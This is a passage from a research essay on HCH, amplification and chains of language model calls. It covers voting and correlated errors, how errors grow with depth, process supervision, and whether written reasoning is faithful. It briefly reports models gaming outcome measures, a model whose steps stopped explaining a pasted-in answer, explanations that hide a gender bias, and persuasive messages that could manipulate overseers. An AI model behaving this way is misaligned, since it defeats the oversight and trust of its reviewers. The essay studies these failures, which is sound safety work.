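With perfect learning, a frozen tree and a trained stage of the same depth would give the same answers, so the choice between them would depend on how much work each takes. The frozen tree takes more work per question, while training takes a lot of work in advance because each stage needs many examples of Hugh working with the previous stage. In practice, learning is imperfect, and mistakes in one stage can carry over to the next.

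Cascades usually use frozen weights, but the definition doesn't require them. Dohan and colleagues say their ideas also apply to models that are trained further, and their examples include STaR. Like amplification, STaR starts each round with a better model. But STaR needs the right answers in advance, whereas amplification gets its training answers from the tree. Amplification can therefore work on questions that have no answer key, but then there is no key for catching the tree's mistakes.

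### Voting among copies

Once the prompt and the weights are fixed, separate samples from a model are independent, like separate throws of one loaded die. This is why self-consistency settles on the model's most common answer, even when that answer is wrong.

Suppose that on 20% of questions, every copy of a model gives the same wrong answer. On the other 80%, each copy is right 87.5% of the time, and the wrong copies all give the same answer. A single copy is then right on 0.8 × 0.875 = 70% of all questions. The table compares this model with one that has a 70% chance of being right on every question.

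| Votes | 20% of questions mislead every copy | 70% chance on every question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| 5 | 78.7% | 83.7% |
| 9 | 79.8% | 90.1% |
| 25 | 80.0% | 98.3% |

No number of votes can take the first model past 80%. The two models look identical to someone who knows only their average accuracy.

Errors are rarely that uniform. If copies were right 30% of the time on the misleading questions, a single copy would be right on 76% of all questions. Five votes would raise this to 82%, but 25 would lower it to about 80%, because the right answer to a misleading question is the minority answer, and a larger vote is less likely to pick it by luck.

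*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) states a more general limit. If all members of a group are wrong on a share β of the questions, no method that picks one of their answers can be right on more than 1 − β of the questions. Voting among copies of one model often has a lower limit. When copies are right 30% of the time on misleading questions, at least one of 25 copies will almost always be right, so β is close to zero. A good verifier could find a correct answer, but a vote would usually reject it.

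Ding measured how often a model's repeated samples agree on a wrong answer. In a graduate course, 53 participants each drew 50 samples per question from versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Some of the questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of them. A smaller check on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7, found high agreement on 88% of 48 questions, and the model was wrong on 36% of those high-agreement questions.

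Ding acknowledges that some of these errors may be mistakes in the answer key. But luck in sampling can't explain most of them. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tested it, even though participants wrote their own prompts.

Part of the agreement came from the order of the answer options. When Ding shuffled the options for 48 of the questions, GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy after voting fell from 50% to 29%. The same option won under every ordering for only 35% of the questions. Fifty samples from one prompt would not have revealed this, because the order is the same in all of them. A program that varies the order or wording between votes gets more information from the same number of calls.

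### Different models share mistakes too

A programmer could put different models at different nodes, whereas HCH by definition uses copies of one human throughout. Whether mixing models helps depends on how differently they fail.

Kim and colleagues examined two large collections of answers to multiple-choice questions and counted how often two models chose the same answer when both were wrong.

| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
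|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A stronger second model therefore has better judgment but is more likely to make the same mistakes as the first.

Shared errors matter in any tree where one call checks another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade the others, it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same answers. The effect was often larger for models from the grader's own company. A checker with the same weights as the node it checks is the extreme case, although a different prompt may make it somewhat more independent.

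Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent opinions a panel of models contains. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. If k judges have an average error correlation of φ, their number of effective votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For this panel, the correlation φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time.

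Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why mixing model families can have little effect. If two checkers accept false claims with probabilities p_1 and p_2, and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both accept a false claim is

p_1 p_2 + ρ √(p_1(1 − p_1) p_2(1 − p_2))

Suppose two checkers each accept a quarter of false claims. Both would accept about 6% of them if their errors were independent, 13% if the correlation were 0.36, and 11% if it were 0.26. Gorbett and colleagues measured this same drop in correlation, from 0.36 to 0.26, when they paired models from different families instead of the same one, using simple classifiers that read a model's verdict from its internal activity. The share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose from 8.4% to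 8.9%. Choosing more accurate checkers would probably help more than choosing unrelated ones.

They also describe a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A program could ask both checkers whether design A costs more to maintain than design B, and then whether it costs less. If the costs differ, a checker that says yes to both questions is wrong about one of them. If both checkers do this, they have made the same error. But the test detects nothing if both consistently pick the wrong design as the more expensive one.

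Correlations between pairs of models also can't show how often the whole group fails together. Three models that are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two, might never all be wrong together, or might all be wrong on a quarter of the questions. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics problems and found that all of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. Only 17 problems account for this result, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

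### Would copies of one human do better?

Copies of Hugh would share his mistakes at least as thoroughly as calls to one model share that model's mistakes. If the copies start in the same state and get the same question, they give the same answer, so a vote among them adds nothing. They can usefully check each other only if they get different questions or different information.

Experiments on repeated guesses by one person are the nearest real evidence. In *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, Fiechter and Kornell (2021) showed people 50 to 100 asterisks for two seconds and asked how many there were. Each person estimated each quantity ten times. A second group did the same task after 12 practice rounds with feedback. Fiechter and Kornell then fitted a curve to show how the error of an average falls as it includes more estimates. The table gives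 the fitted squared errors as a proportion of the true number squared.

| Group | One estimate | Unlimited estimates from one person | Unlimited estimates from different people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | about 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.045 |
| With practice | about 0.026 | 0.021 | 0.003 |

Without practice, averaging one person's estimates removed about a third of the error, and averaging different people's estimates removed about two-thirds. After practice, people gave nearly the same answer every time, so the gain from averaging their own estimates was indistinguishable from zero, but averaging different people's estimates still reduced the error. If this applies to harder questions, copies of an expert would be especially poor at catching the expert's errors, much as the more consistent models in Ding's study were. It may not, because counting asterisks is very different from planning a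 transit system, and one person guessing ten times is not quite the same as ten copies of that person.

A person's second guess is more useful when it depends less on the first. In an experiment by Vul and Pashler, which *Measuring the crowd within again* set out to replicate, averaging two guesses helped more when they were made three weeks apart. *Fermian guesstimation can boost the wisdom-of-the-inner-crowd* describes Herzog and Hertwig's quicker method. They asked people to date historical events, then to assume their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, and give another. The average of the two was typically closer to the truth than the first estimate. Hugh could give a copy the same instruction, and a programmer could include it in a model's prompt.

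The bigger difference is in what counts as an error. Christiano proposed HCH as a definition of Hugh's considered judgment. If Hugh consistently gives too little weight to tram noise, and no amount of consultation changes this, that weighting is part of the answer HCH is supposed to give, even though it may be bad for the city. A language model's habitual bias isn't part of the intended answer in this way, because the model doesn't stand in for a particular person whose judgment anyone wanted to know.

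### How errors grow with depth

Even errors that copies don't share can ruin a large tree. Suppose each node independently has a 95% chance of being right, and the tree succeeds only if every node is right. A tree of seven nodes then succeeds about 70% of the time. If each question is split in two, adding a level makes 15 nodes and lowers the success rate to 46%, and adding another makes 31 nodes and lowers it to 20%. Real questions often don't require every node to be exactly right. For example, a slightly wrong estimate of construction costs may not change the choice of design.

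EleutherAI, an open research group, ran an early test of this with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. In one task, the model evaluated nested arithmetic such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6, either directly or by writing out each step within a single call. In the other, it evaluated functions defined in terms of one another, so evaluating one meant first evaluating several more. For this second task, separate calls split the problem and recombined the results, so the calls formed a real tree. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

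| Depth | Nested arithmetic, step by step | Nested arithmetic, direct | Branched functions, split up | Branched functions, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.35 | 15.40 | 22.0 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 39.45 | 4.40 | 5.7 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 17.20 | 1.60 | 0.9 | 0.0 |

Splitting the problem helped at every depth, but accuracy still fell quickly as depth increased, and faster for the branched problems. EleutherAI also padded the direct prompts with spaces, to give the model as much computing time as it had when writing out the steps. This lowered accuracy slightly, so the benefit came from the written steps themselves.

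Performance on nested arithmetic declined both because there were more steps and because each step was more likely to contain a mistake. The share of steps with a mistake rose from 34% at depth 1 to 80% at depth 3, because each step had to copy out a longer expression. The share of badly formed responses rose from 4.5% to 46%. Good factored cognition would keep each step about the same size, however large the whole problem was.

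The branched test may also have had its own source of shared error. One of the worked examples printed with it reduces 4 × 8 + 4 × 11 to 35 + 38, then gives the correct total of 76. Others state one value for a function but calculate with another. If these examples were in the prompts, every call that recombined results was given the same faulty examples.

In a third test, on word problems with five options, GPT-3 scored between 20.8% and 22.5%, barely above chance, with or without written reasoning. EleutherAI suspected that the data was too messy and that the individual steps were still too hard. Current models can easily do arithmetic like this, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but errors still multiply in the same way.

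### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed that voting at every step can stop errors from accumulating. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Their 20-disk version takes 1,048,575 moves, and a single wrong move would have counted as failure.

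The MAKER system used GPT-4.1 mini and had each call make one move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, both of which went into the next prompt. For each move, the program kept sampling answers until one was three votes ahead of every other.

If a sample is right with probability p and all wrong samples agree, the answer that first gets k votes ahead is right with probability

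1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

With an error rate of one in a thousand per step, taking a single sample at each step would produce about a thousand mistakes over the whole puzzle. Requiring a lead of two votes would give a 35% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of three would raise that to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even much longer tasks would need few extra votes per step.

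This only works if p is above 0.5 at every step. If the model were right only 40% of the time at one step, a lead of three would get that step right 23% of the time, and a larger lead would make things worse. Meyerson and colleagues therefore tried to prevent errors that recur whenever the model is given a particular position. They discarded responses that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (pieces of text, often parts of words), since these tended to appear when the model's reasoning had gone wrong. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong at no more than one or two steps. This happened much more often without the filters, which reduced the number.

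The printed responses show that one step still needed 18 votes because the model sometimes read one peg's list of disks in reverse. The prompt lists the disks on each peg from bottom to top, but some samples treated disk 14, at the bottom, as the top disk. This led to two wrong answers. Both moved disk 13 to that peg but wrote it at opposite ends of the list, so the program counted them separately. This probably helped the right answer win by splitting the votes of samples that had made the same mistake.

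MAKER solved the whole puzzle without an error, which is strong evidence that a small, imperfect model can carry out a very long procedure. But the prompt already contained the procedure. The steps formed a chain, and the model never had to decide how to split the task. Meyerson and colleagues deliberately tested only whether models could carry out a known plan.

In a smaller experiment, the model also did the splitting. Some calls proposed ways to divide a multiplication problem into two simpler ones, others voted on the proposals, and the program repeated this for the simpler problems before combining the results. With enough votes, GPT-4.1 mini solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers.

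This is much closer to HCH, since the model chooses the sub-questions. It also extends voting to how a question is split, which is harder to judge than a sum. In multiplication, a bad split eventually produces a wrong number that someone can check. For a transit plan, a vote among copies would show which split the model prefers, but all the copies might leave out the same consideration.

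## What passes between the calls, and whether the safety argument for HCH carries over

If every copy of a model leaves the same consideration out of a transit plan, a person who reads the intermediate steps may still notice. Both constructions allow this because their nodes communicate only through messages. Hugh learns about construction costs only from what his copy writes back, and a call in a cascade gets information about earlier calls only from the strings in its prompt. A reader can therefore see everything that passed between two nodes, and can check one step without following the rest.

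A reader can also replace a step in the trace. For example, a planner who thinks an estimate of maintenance costs is too low can overwrite it with a higher one, rerun the later calls a few times, and see whether the choice of design changes. Overwriting leaves the earlier strings unchanged, so it isolates the effect of the estimate, whereas conditioning on a high estimate would also make earlier strings that tend to lead to high estimates more likely.

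### Supervising steps instead of results

In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun made Ought's case for building AI systems from readable steps. Instead of supervising outcomes, which means training a whole system to produce final results that score well, people can supervise the process by dividing work into steps they understand and checking each one. Similarly, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched many similar telescopes succeed.

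Dividing a system into separate parts does not guarantee that a person can understand what passes between them. MuZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess, has one network that represents the position, one that predicts how it will change, and one that evaluates it. But training adjusts all three together to get good results, so the network that predicts changes need not represent the game in a way a person would recognize.

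Process supervision should help most where outcomes arrive too late to learn from. A city might wait 30 years to find out whether it chose the right transit design, but someone can check today whether a ridership forecast uses sensible assumptions. Stuhlmüller and Byun also expect process supervision to be safer than training on outcomes. Any measure of outcomes only approximates what people want, and a capable enough system trained on it may find unwanted ways to score well, such as tampering with the measurement. Both the safety benefit and the benefit where outcomes arrive late depend on factored cognition.

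They also saw that developers might abandon the approach because training all the steps together nearly always improves any single measure of performance, though the steps then lose their separate meanings. They suggested that a process-based system could guard against this by reviewing proposed changes and rejecting those that blurred a part's role. A commenter doubted that anyone maintaining a real system would add such a rule, given the pressure to improve results. The commenter saw more hope in economics, because many products can share the cost of training one general component, such as a vision network for robots.

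The doubt seems justified. In Phan and colleagues' experiment, the model that learned to paste in the right answer still wrote its steps in plain English, but the steps no longer explained the answer.

### Finding the step that failed

In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) tested whether developers could improve a program by reading its steps. They worked on Elicit, Ought's research assistant, which answers questions about scientific papers. A developer starts with a simple program and runs it on papers for which people have already written the right answers. A viewer called ICE shows each run as a tree of function calls, with the exact prompt and reply for each. The developer finds the call that went wrong, improves it by splitting it further or giving it more context, and repeats the process.

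One task was to decide whether a medical trial had used a placebo. The original program ranked a paper's paragraphs by relevance and had a model answer from the top one. It got 14 trials wrong, all of which had used a placebo. The traces showed that in every case the ranking had not put the clearest passage first, and in ten cases the chosen paragraph contained no evidence of a placebo.

The new program asked about a placebo in every paragraph and combined the replies. It also had a second route, which listed the groups in the trial and asked whether any looked like a placebo group. Accuracy rose from 71% to 98%, but it took the traces to show that the second route had contributed almost nothing. Whenever it found a likely placebo group, it also concluded that participants might have known which group they were in, and returned "unclear".

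| Task | Test answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the trial use a placebo? | 48 | 71% | 98% |
| What was the placebo? | 20 | 25% | 65% |
| Which experiments does the paper report? | 50 | 40% | 70% |
| Which groups did each experiment have? | 50 | 55% | 86% |
| How well did participants stick to the treatment? | 135 | 53% | 70% |
| Questions about language-processing papers | 100 | 38% | 69% |

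On the question about sticking to the treatment, 51 of the original program's 64 errors were claims that the paper didn't mention the subject when it did. All 51 came from choosing the wrong paragraph. To fix this, the developers measured how likely the model was to follow each paragraph with a sentence saying that the excerpt did not contain the answer, and kept the paragraphs for which this was least likely. They then added worked examples to the prompt used to write the final answer. Missed mentions fell to 18, although false claims that the paper did discuss the subject rose from 6 to 12.

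The last row tests whether the improvements carry over, because the developers designed that program for medical trials. The gains there are encouraging, but some of the others are less impressive than they look. A simple keyword search scored 94% on the first task (though only 10% on the second), and most of the new programs worked by helping a model limited to about 4,000 tokens use a long paper, which current models can read all at once.

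The developers also had the right answers throughout, and used them to choose which runs to inspect. The study is good evidence that readable steps make a program easier to repair, but it doesn't test the case that matters most to Ought, in which nobody knows the right answer and a reader has to judge each step by its own logic.

Reppert and colleagues list the 2022 cascades paper among earlier work on process supervision and thank Christiano for thoughts on splitting tasks. So by 2023, one research group was drawing on both lines of work.

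### Whether the text carries the reasoning

Reading a step is useful only if the answer depends on it. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (Luo, Nahian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an example from earlier research in which the answer did not. GPT-3.5 had to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job and picked the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and nothing else, it picked the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned skills and age but never gave gender as a reason.

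Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, give three conditions that written reasoning should meet. In the notation used for cascades, with question Q, thought T and answer A, they are:

- H(A | T) is low. Someone who reads the thought has little doubt about the answer.
- I(Q; A | T) is close to zero. Once we know the thought, the question provides almost no further information about the answer.
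- Changing T changes A. The model actually uses the thought.

The explanations in the nursing example fail the second condition, because gender affects the choice without appearing in the text. A programmer can guarantee this condition by leaving the question out of the final call's prompt, as selection-inference does for its deductions. Reppert and colleagues likewise argue that if a second call receives the reasoning and nothing else that would let it solve the task directly, the reasoning must have contributed to the answer.

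But this guarantee covers only the final call. The earlier call that wrote the thought had the candidates' genders in its input. It might have written that the woman has better problem-solving skills because she is a woman, and the final call would then faithfully follow that biased thought.

The main experiment on separate calls is in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023). It used an Anthropic model with the same base as Claude 1.3 and 300 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests to compare ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning with two ways of using sub-questions. In one, the model wrote and answered the sub-questions in a single running text. In the other, called factored decomposition, each sub-question went to a separate call that was given neither the original question nor the other sub-questions.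 A final call then received the original question and all the sub-answers.

Researchers can't observe a model's reasoning directly, so they used indirect tests. They cut the written reasoning short at each step to see how much of it the model needed before it settled on its final answer. They also planted a mistake in one step, let the model write the rest, and checked whether the answer changed. In both tests, a larger effect suggests that the model relies on the written reasoning. In a third test, they added misleading cues that the model was unlikely to mention, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer. A smaller effect is better in this test, because the written reasoning would probably leave out the cue's influence.

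| Measure | Chain of thought | Sub-questions, one text | Sub-questions, separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers that changed after a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Change in accuracy when a user suggests a wrong answer | −21.3 points | −29.1 points | −9.2 points |
| Change in accuracy when every worked example has answer A | −1.2 points | −2.8 points | +2.1 points |

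Separate calls scored about four points lower on accuracy than chain of thought, but did best on every faithfulness test. The differences in the last row are small, and the gain there is probably noise. Writing the sub-questions in a single text (middle column) made the model more sensitive to planted mistakes but also more likely to follow a user's wrong suggestion. Protection from the suggestion therefore seems to come from keeping the sub-questions in separate calls, not from the question-and-answer format. Separation didn't remove the effect completely, because the calls that write the sub-questions and the final answer still see the suggestion.

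*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that models reading a finished chain of reasoning tend to copy the answer it states instead of following the steps again. In the examples printed by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, the chain of thought ends with an answer, but the lists of sub-questions do not. If a chain recovered from a planted mistake and restated its original answer, the final call could copy that answer. This may account for part of the gap between 9.6% and 28.7% in the test with planted mistakes. It doesn't affect the result for suggested answers.

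A model's reliance on its messages makes its reasoning faithful, but it also lets errors in those messages pass up the tree. With separate calls, one planted mistake changed a third of the answers.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Luo and colleagues repeated the method with separate calls on three open models, using questions designed to bring out social biases. They measured how much each fact in a question affected the answer and how often the explanation credited that fact, then correlated the two. Separate calls raised the correlation on all three models, from 0.78 to 0.83, from 0.73 to 0.78, and from 0.62 to 0.72, but these gains are small and the uncertainty ranges overlap. On Qwen3.5-27B, the researchers also counted the influential facts that the explanations left out, and separate calls did not reduce that number.

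They think this is because the call that writes the sub-questions still receives the whole input. In their own method, they delete every fact that the model did not credit in its explanation, then ask the question again in a new context. In the nursing example, the second call would not receive either candidate's gender. This reduced the number of hidden influences on Qwen3.5-27B from 12 to 6. Combining the method with separate calls raised the correlations to 0.89, 0.84 and 0.80. It works less well when a model credits different facts each time, because the deletions then vary too.

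Models still often fail to report what influenced their answers. Jia and colleagues added hints to hard science questions. When a hint changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence 89.4% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B only 54.3%. The researchers also changed how models train, for example by preventing the answer from drawing directly on the prompt during updates, which made shortcuts more visible in the written reasoning. A cascade can block this direct route from prompt to answer without any training by passing fewer strings to a call.

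The difficulty of the question also matters. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used simple classifiers to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. On easier questions, the classifiers could often predict the answer almost from the start, while the model went on writing as if the answer were still undecided. On harder questions, the answer emerged gradually, both internally and in the text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) likewise cites 2025 findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when a model can't get the answer right without it.

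These results are partly good news for trees of calls. If each sub-question is easy, the model may do most of the work of answering it invisibly inside one call, but a reader can check a short, easy answer without knowing how the model got it. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) studies a way to look inside a call by comparing a model's written reasoning with its internal states, layer by layer.

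The greater risk is at the top of the tree. A strong model may be able to choose a transit design without help, so the replies it collects may have little effect on its choice. Someone reading those replies would then learn little about why it chose that design. This problem should grow as models improve and can answer more questions without help, unless the program withholds information from the top call.

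### Passing on data that nobody has read

Readable messages have to be short, but much of the data a task depends on is long. Strong HCH solves this with pointers, which are labels that Hugh can open or pass on unopened. In an example from Ought's taxonomy, a worker has to summarize a book but sees only its first few sentences and a label for the rest. The worker can give that label to someone else without opening it.

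Data behind a label also cannot influence a worker who never opens it. The nursing question, for example, could hide each candidate's gender this way. A reply written without opening a label is valid for any data the label might stand for, so Ought saves work by storing such replies and reusing them. Ought also suggests that workers could examine a text in small pieces behind labels if reading it whole would confuse or manipulate a person.

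In programs that call models, ordinary variables do much of this job.

| Program | What stays outside a call's prompt | Who decides what a call reads |
|---|---|---|
| Strong HCH | Any data behind a label | Hugh, by opening labels |
| Iterated Decomposition | Most of the paper | The programmer, through a ranking or filtering step |
| Factored decomposition | Other sub-questions and their answers | The model, when it writes each sub-question |
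| Recursive Language Model | The full input | The root model, by writing code |

In factored decomposition, a sub-question can refer to an answer that does not exist yet. For example, a sub-question might be "How much would it cost to build as many kilometers of track as the answer to question 1?" The reference is only a placeholder, because once question 1 has an answer, the model reads the number and writes it into the sub-question before sending it. A Recursive Language Model comes closer to strong HCH, because the root can return the contents of a variable it has never read in full.

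Pointers to workers are easier to build with models than with people. Ought notes that nobody can return a human to an earlier state of mind, so a real system would have to give the saved notes to a new worker, who might not reach a similar understanding. A model call starts with only its weights and its prompt. To ask the cost node what happens if interest rates double, a program can save that node's text, add the new question, and run the model again. It can repeat this any number of times from the same saved text.

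Pointers make the tree harder to supervise. A reply such as "design A is better, for the reasons behind label 1" is short and clear, but the label might stand for a thousand pages that no single node has read. Ought proposes a command that turns the whole tree into data, so that workers can inspect it for problems that aren't visible from any single node. Ought acknowledges that this may be circular, because understanding a large computation piece by piece may be as hard as solving the original problem that way.

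### Whether hard problems can be split at all

Both process supervision and HCH assume that a hard problem has parts that different nodes can work on separately. Some alignment researchers doubt this because companies and government offices already divide problems among many people with limited time, and often do it badly. They argue that the ability to find clean boundaries between tasks is scarce, and that selfishness can't be the whole explanation because most people in these organizations are honestly trying to help.

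In engineering, for example, the best solution to a problem with a laser may be a change to the software, and a problem with a circuit may disappear once someone realizes what the customer actually needs. An engineer sees such solutions only by knowing something about all the parts. Ten engineers can design a complex device if they constantly explain things to one another, but a hundred engineers with a tenth of the time each would probably fail. Skeptics also argue that a business owner who is an expert in contract law usually writes a better contract than an owner and a lawyer working together, even though businesses have had centuries and plenty of money to make such collaboration work better.

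Ought tested the idea on people, using mathematical programming puzzles. Each person worked for a few minutes, left notes in a shared document, and handed the puzzle to the next person. One participant reported that people spent most of their turns catching up and repeated one another's work. Eventually someone would ignore the notes and solve the whole puzzle alone.

This counts against long chains of short turns, but less clearly against HCH. The relay used iteration, whereas in HCH Hugh would read only the replies he had asked for. He would still have to find a good way to split the puzzle, and the skeptics' main claim is that people usually can't.

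Defenders of HCH responded in several ways:

- Copies of one person share the same goals. Economic theories often trace the waste in organizations to members who want different things. Skeptics answered that people who agree on goals still lack information about one another's costs. In one shared house during the pandemic, for example, housemates trusted each other's honesty but spent hours every week negotiating rules about infection risk. A simple charge for each unit of risk replaced most of that work.
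- One person can learn a detailed method for working together, and every copy will then know it. A company has to train each employee separately. The main skeptic accepted this point but said that researchers should then make such methods central to their proposals and test them on people.
- The tree can be far larger than any organization. With two sub-questions per node, 100 rounds of amplification would approximate a tree of about 2^100 workers. Skeptics answered that real organizations usually get worse as they grow, and that nobody has shown why this would reverse at enormous sizes.

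A group can always match its best member by letting that person do everything, but this doesn't help HCH, because in HCH each person should do only a small part. Factories and markets show that some problems divide well. People disagree about whether all the important ones do, and a single part that nobody can split could stop the whole effort.

The skeptics also worry about persuasive messages. A copy deep in the tree might ignore its question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is convincing, the next copy may pass it on, whether or not it is true. Across a huge tree, the messages that reach the top may be the ones copies are most inclined to repeat, even if nobody intends this.

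### Which of these arguments apply to model calls

The simplest argument for HCH's safety is that a well-meaning person sits at every node, thinks in familiar human terms, and writes messages that others can read. Cascades also pass readable messages, but a model replaces the person at each node, so good behavior there has to come from the model's training and prompt.

HCH does not have to rely on common sense, however. A safety team could write a manual on how to split questions, test it on many people, and train Hugh to follow it closely. In the extreme case, the team could write out the right sub-questions for 100 million possible queries and replace Hugh with a table. Confidence in the result would then come mainly from the team's preparation. The objection is that this gives up part of HCH's original appeal, which was that people could reason in ways they endorse before researchers had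 solved every important problem of reasoning. Some of that benefit remains with a trained person, who can still notice a typo or an odd question that a table would mishandle.

The version with a manual describes cascades well. A prompt is a manual that the programmer writes once and every call receives, so the defenders' point about shared methods also applies well to models. The gains that Recursive Language Models got from written hints support this.

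The problem of boundaries applies to models too. Radhakrishnan and colleagues saw their model write sub-questions that nobody could answer without more context, then sometimes repeat them unchanged. Reppert and colleagues found that single paragraphs often didn't specify which trial they described. Adding the missing context in brackets raised accuracy from 55% to 75% on identifying the groups in a trial, but only from 53% to 54% on whether participants had stuck to the treatment. They also cite earlier research in which a model got about 40% of questions wrong even when it had answered all their sub-questions correctly.

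Larger models seem to be better at splitting questions. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) concludes that models with around 70 billion parameters or more can often split multi-step factual questions on their own, and that weaker models are less dependable. These questions have fairly obvious parts, so the finding doesn't settle the dispute about harder ones.

The concern about persuasive messages also seems to apply, at least on a small scale. When a user added one sentence suggesting a wrong answer, chain-of-thought accuracy fell by 21 points, and a confident but irrelevant reply from another node could plausibly have a similar effect. Separate calls would limit how far such a reply spreads among sibling nodes, but the node that asked would still receive it.

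Models differ most from human workers in how much they can read. People in Ought's relay spent their few minutes catching up on notes, while a current model can read a long document in seconds. A programmer can therefore give each call a much larger share of the problem and split it in fewer awkward places. But a person then has to check a longer and harder piece of work for each call, which weakens the main safety reason for splitting the problem.

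## Whether the recursion ends

A tree of questions produces an answer only if every branch eventually ends. Neither the definition of HCH nor the eight-line program that imitates it guarantees this.

If Hugh passes every question to the machine unchanged and repeats its answer, every copy below him does the same, and nobody ever works on the question. Vaniver, a commenter on Christiano's post, pointed out that some strategies Hugh could use fail this way. A time limit for each copy would not help, because each one needs only a few seconds and his clock stops while the copies below him work.

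Another commenter, Richard Kennaway, asked how a copy far down the tree could do anything different from Hugh. The copies are identical to him, so if Hugh passes a question on, a copy a thousand levels down will pass that question on too. Only the question can change from one level to the next. Kennaway suggested that Hugh should ask the machine only questions smaller than his own, in some well-founded order, meaning one that cannot go down forever.

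### When HCH has several answers, or none

If Hugh passes every question to the machine and returns its answer, H(Q, M) is M(Q), and the equation for HCH, M(Q) = H(Q, M), becomes M(Q) = M(Q), which every machine satisfies. A machine that always recommends the first transit design therefore fits the definition of HCH, as does one that always recommends the second.

In 2018, cousin_it raised this problem in the comments, noting that HCH is a fixed point and that there are probably many fixed points, some of them strange. For example, HCH might return a "universal answer" that brainwashes any human who reads it into giving the same answer. Christiano, posting as paulfchristiano, agreed that if the queries are not well-founded, the definition allows a class of solutions, even for one particular human. He thought that if one of the solutions was bad, somebody would have to rule it out, and he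 would not count on a method happening to find the right one.

Several solutions can arise without any brainwashing. Suppose the copy who estimates ridership asks what the fare will be, and the copy who sets the fare asks how many people will ride. Low fares might fill the trams and so bring in enough money to keep fares low. But high fares might drive riders away, leaving so few that fares must stay high to cover costs. A machine that gives either pair of answers is consistent, but two copies who keep asking each other will never reach either pair.

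The equation can also have no solution. If Hugh asks the machine the same yes-or-no question he was given and then says the opposite of its answer, no machine can answer exactly as he does. A machine that answered at random, saying yes with probability x, would be consistent in its probabilities if x = 1 − x, so x would be one half.

If the sub-questions are well-founded, there is exactly one solution. Hugh's own judgment determines the answers to questions he handles without help. Those answers determine the answers to questions that depend only on them, and so on up the tree. For the universal answer to appear, some copy would then have to write it without having read it, which is possible but much less mysterious than every copy having read it from another.

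cousin_it also asked whether an approximation to HCH would lead to the right fixed point. In iterated amplification, this can depend on where training starts. If Hugh passes everything on, the team of Hugh and the model gives the same answers as the model alone, so training has nothing to change. In the 2018 experiments the model started with random answers, and those would have survived. If Hugh always contradicts the machine, the verdict would flip in every round.

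Vaniver suggested, more practically, that Hugh answer the questions he can and divide those that are too complicated. Hugh could also send each copy the list of questions above it in the tree, so that the copy who sets the fare would see that someone higher up had already asked about ridership. The list would only reveal the circle, so that copy would still have to break it by assuming a number of riders, or report that he didn't know how to make progress.

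### The least solution

When a recursive procedure's equation has several solutions, programming-language researchers normally choose the least one. *Reasoning about Recursive Probabilistic Programs* (Olmedo, Kaminski and colleagues, 2016) defines the meaning of a recursive procedure as the limit of a series of approximations. The first approximation fails as soon as it is called. Each later one is the body of the procedure with its recursive calls replaced by the previous approximation. The paper proves that the limit equals the least solution of the procedure's equation.

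The recursive program for HCH had an equation of this kind, with the distribution P(A | Q) on both sides. To find its least solution, we start with

P_0(A | Q) = 0 for every answer A

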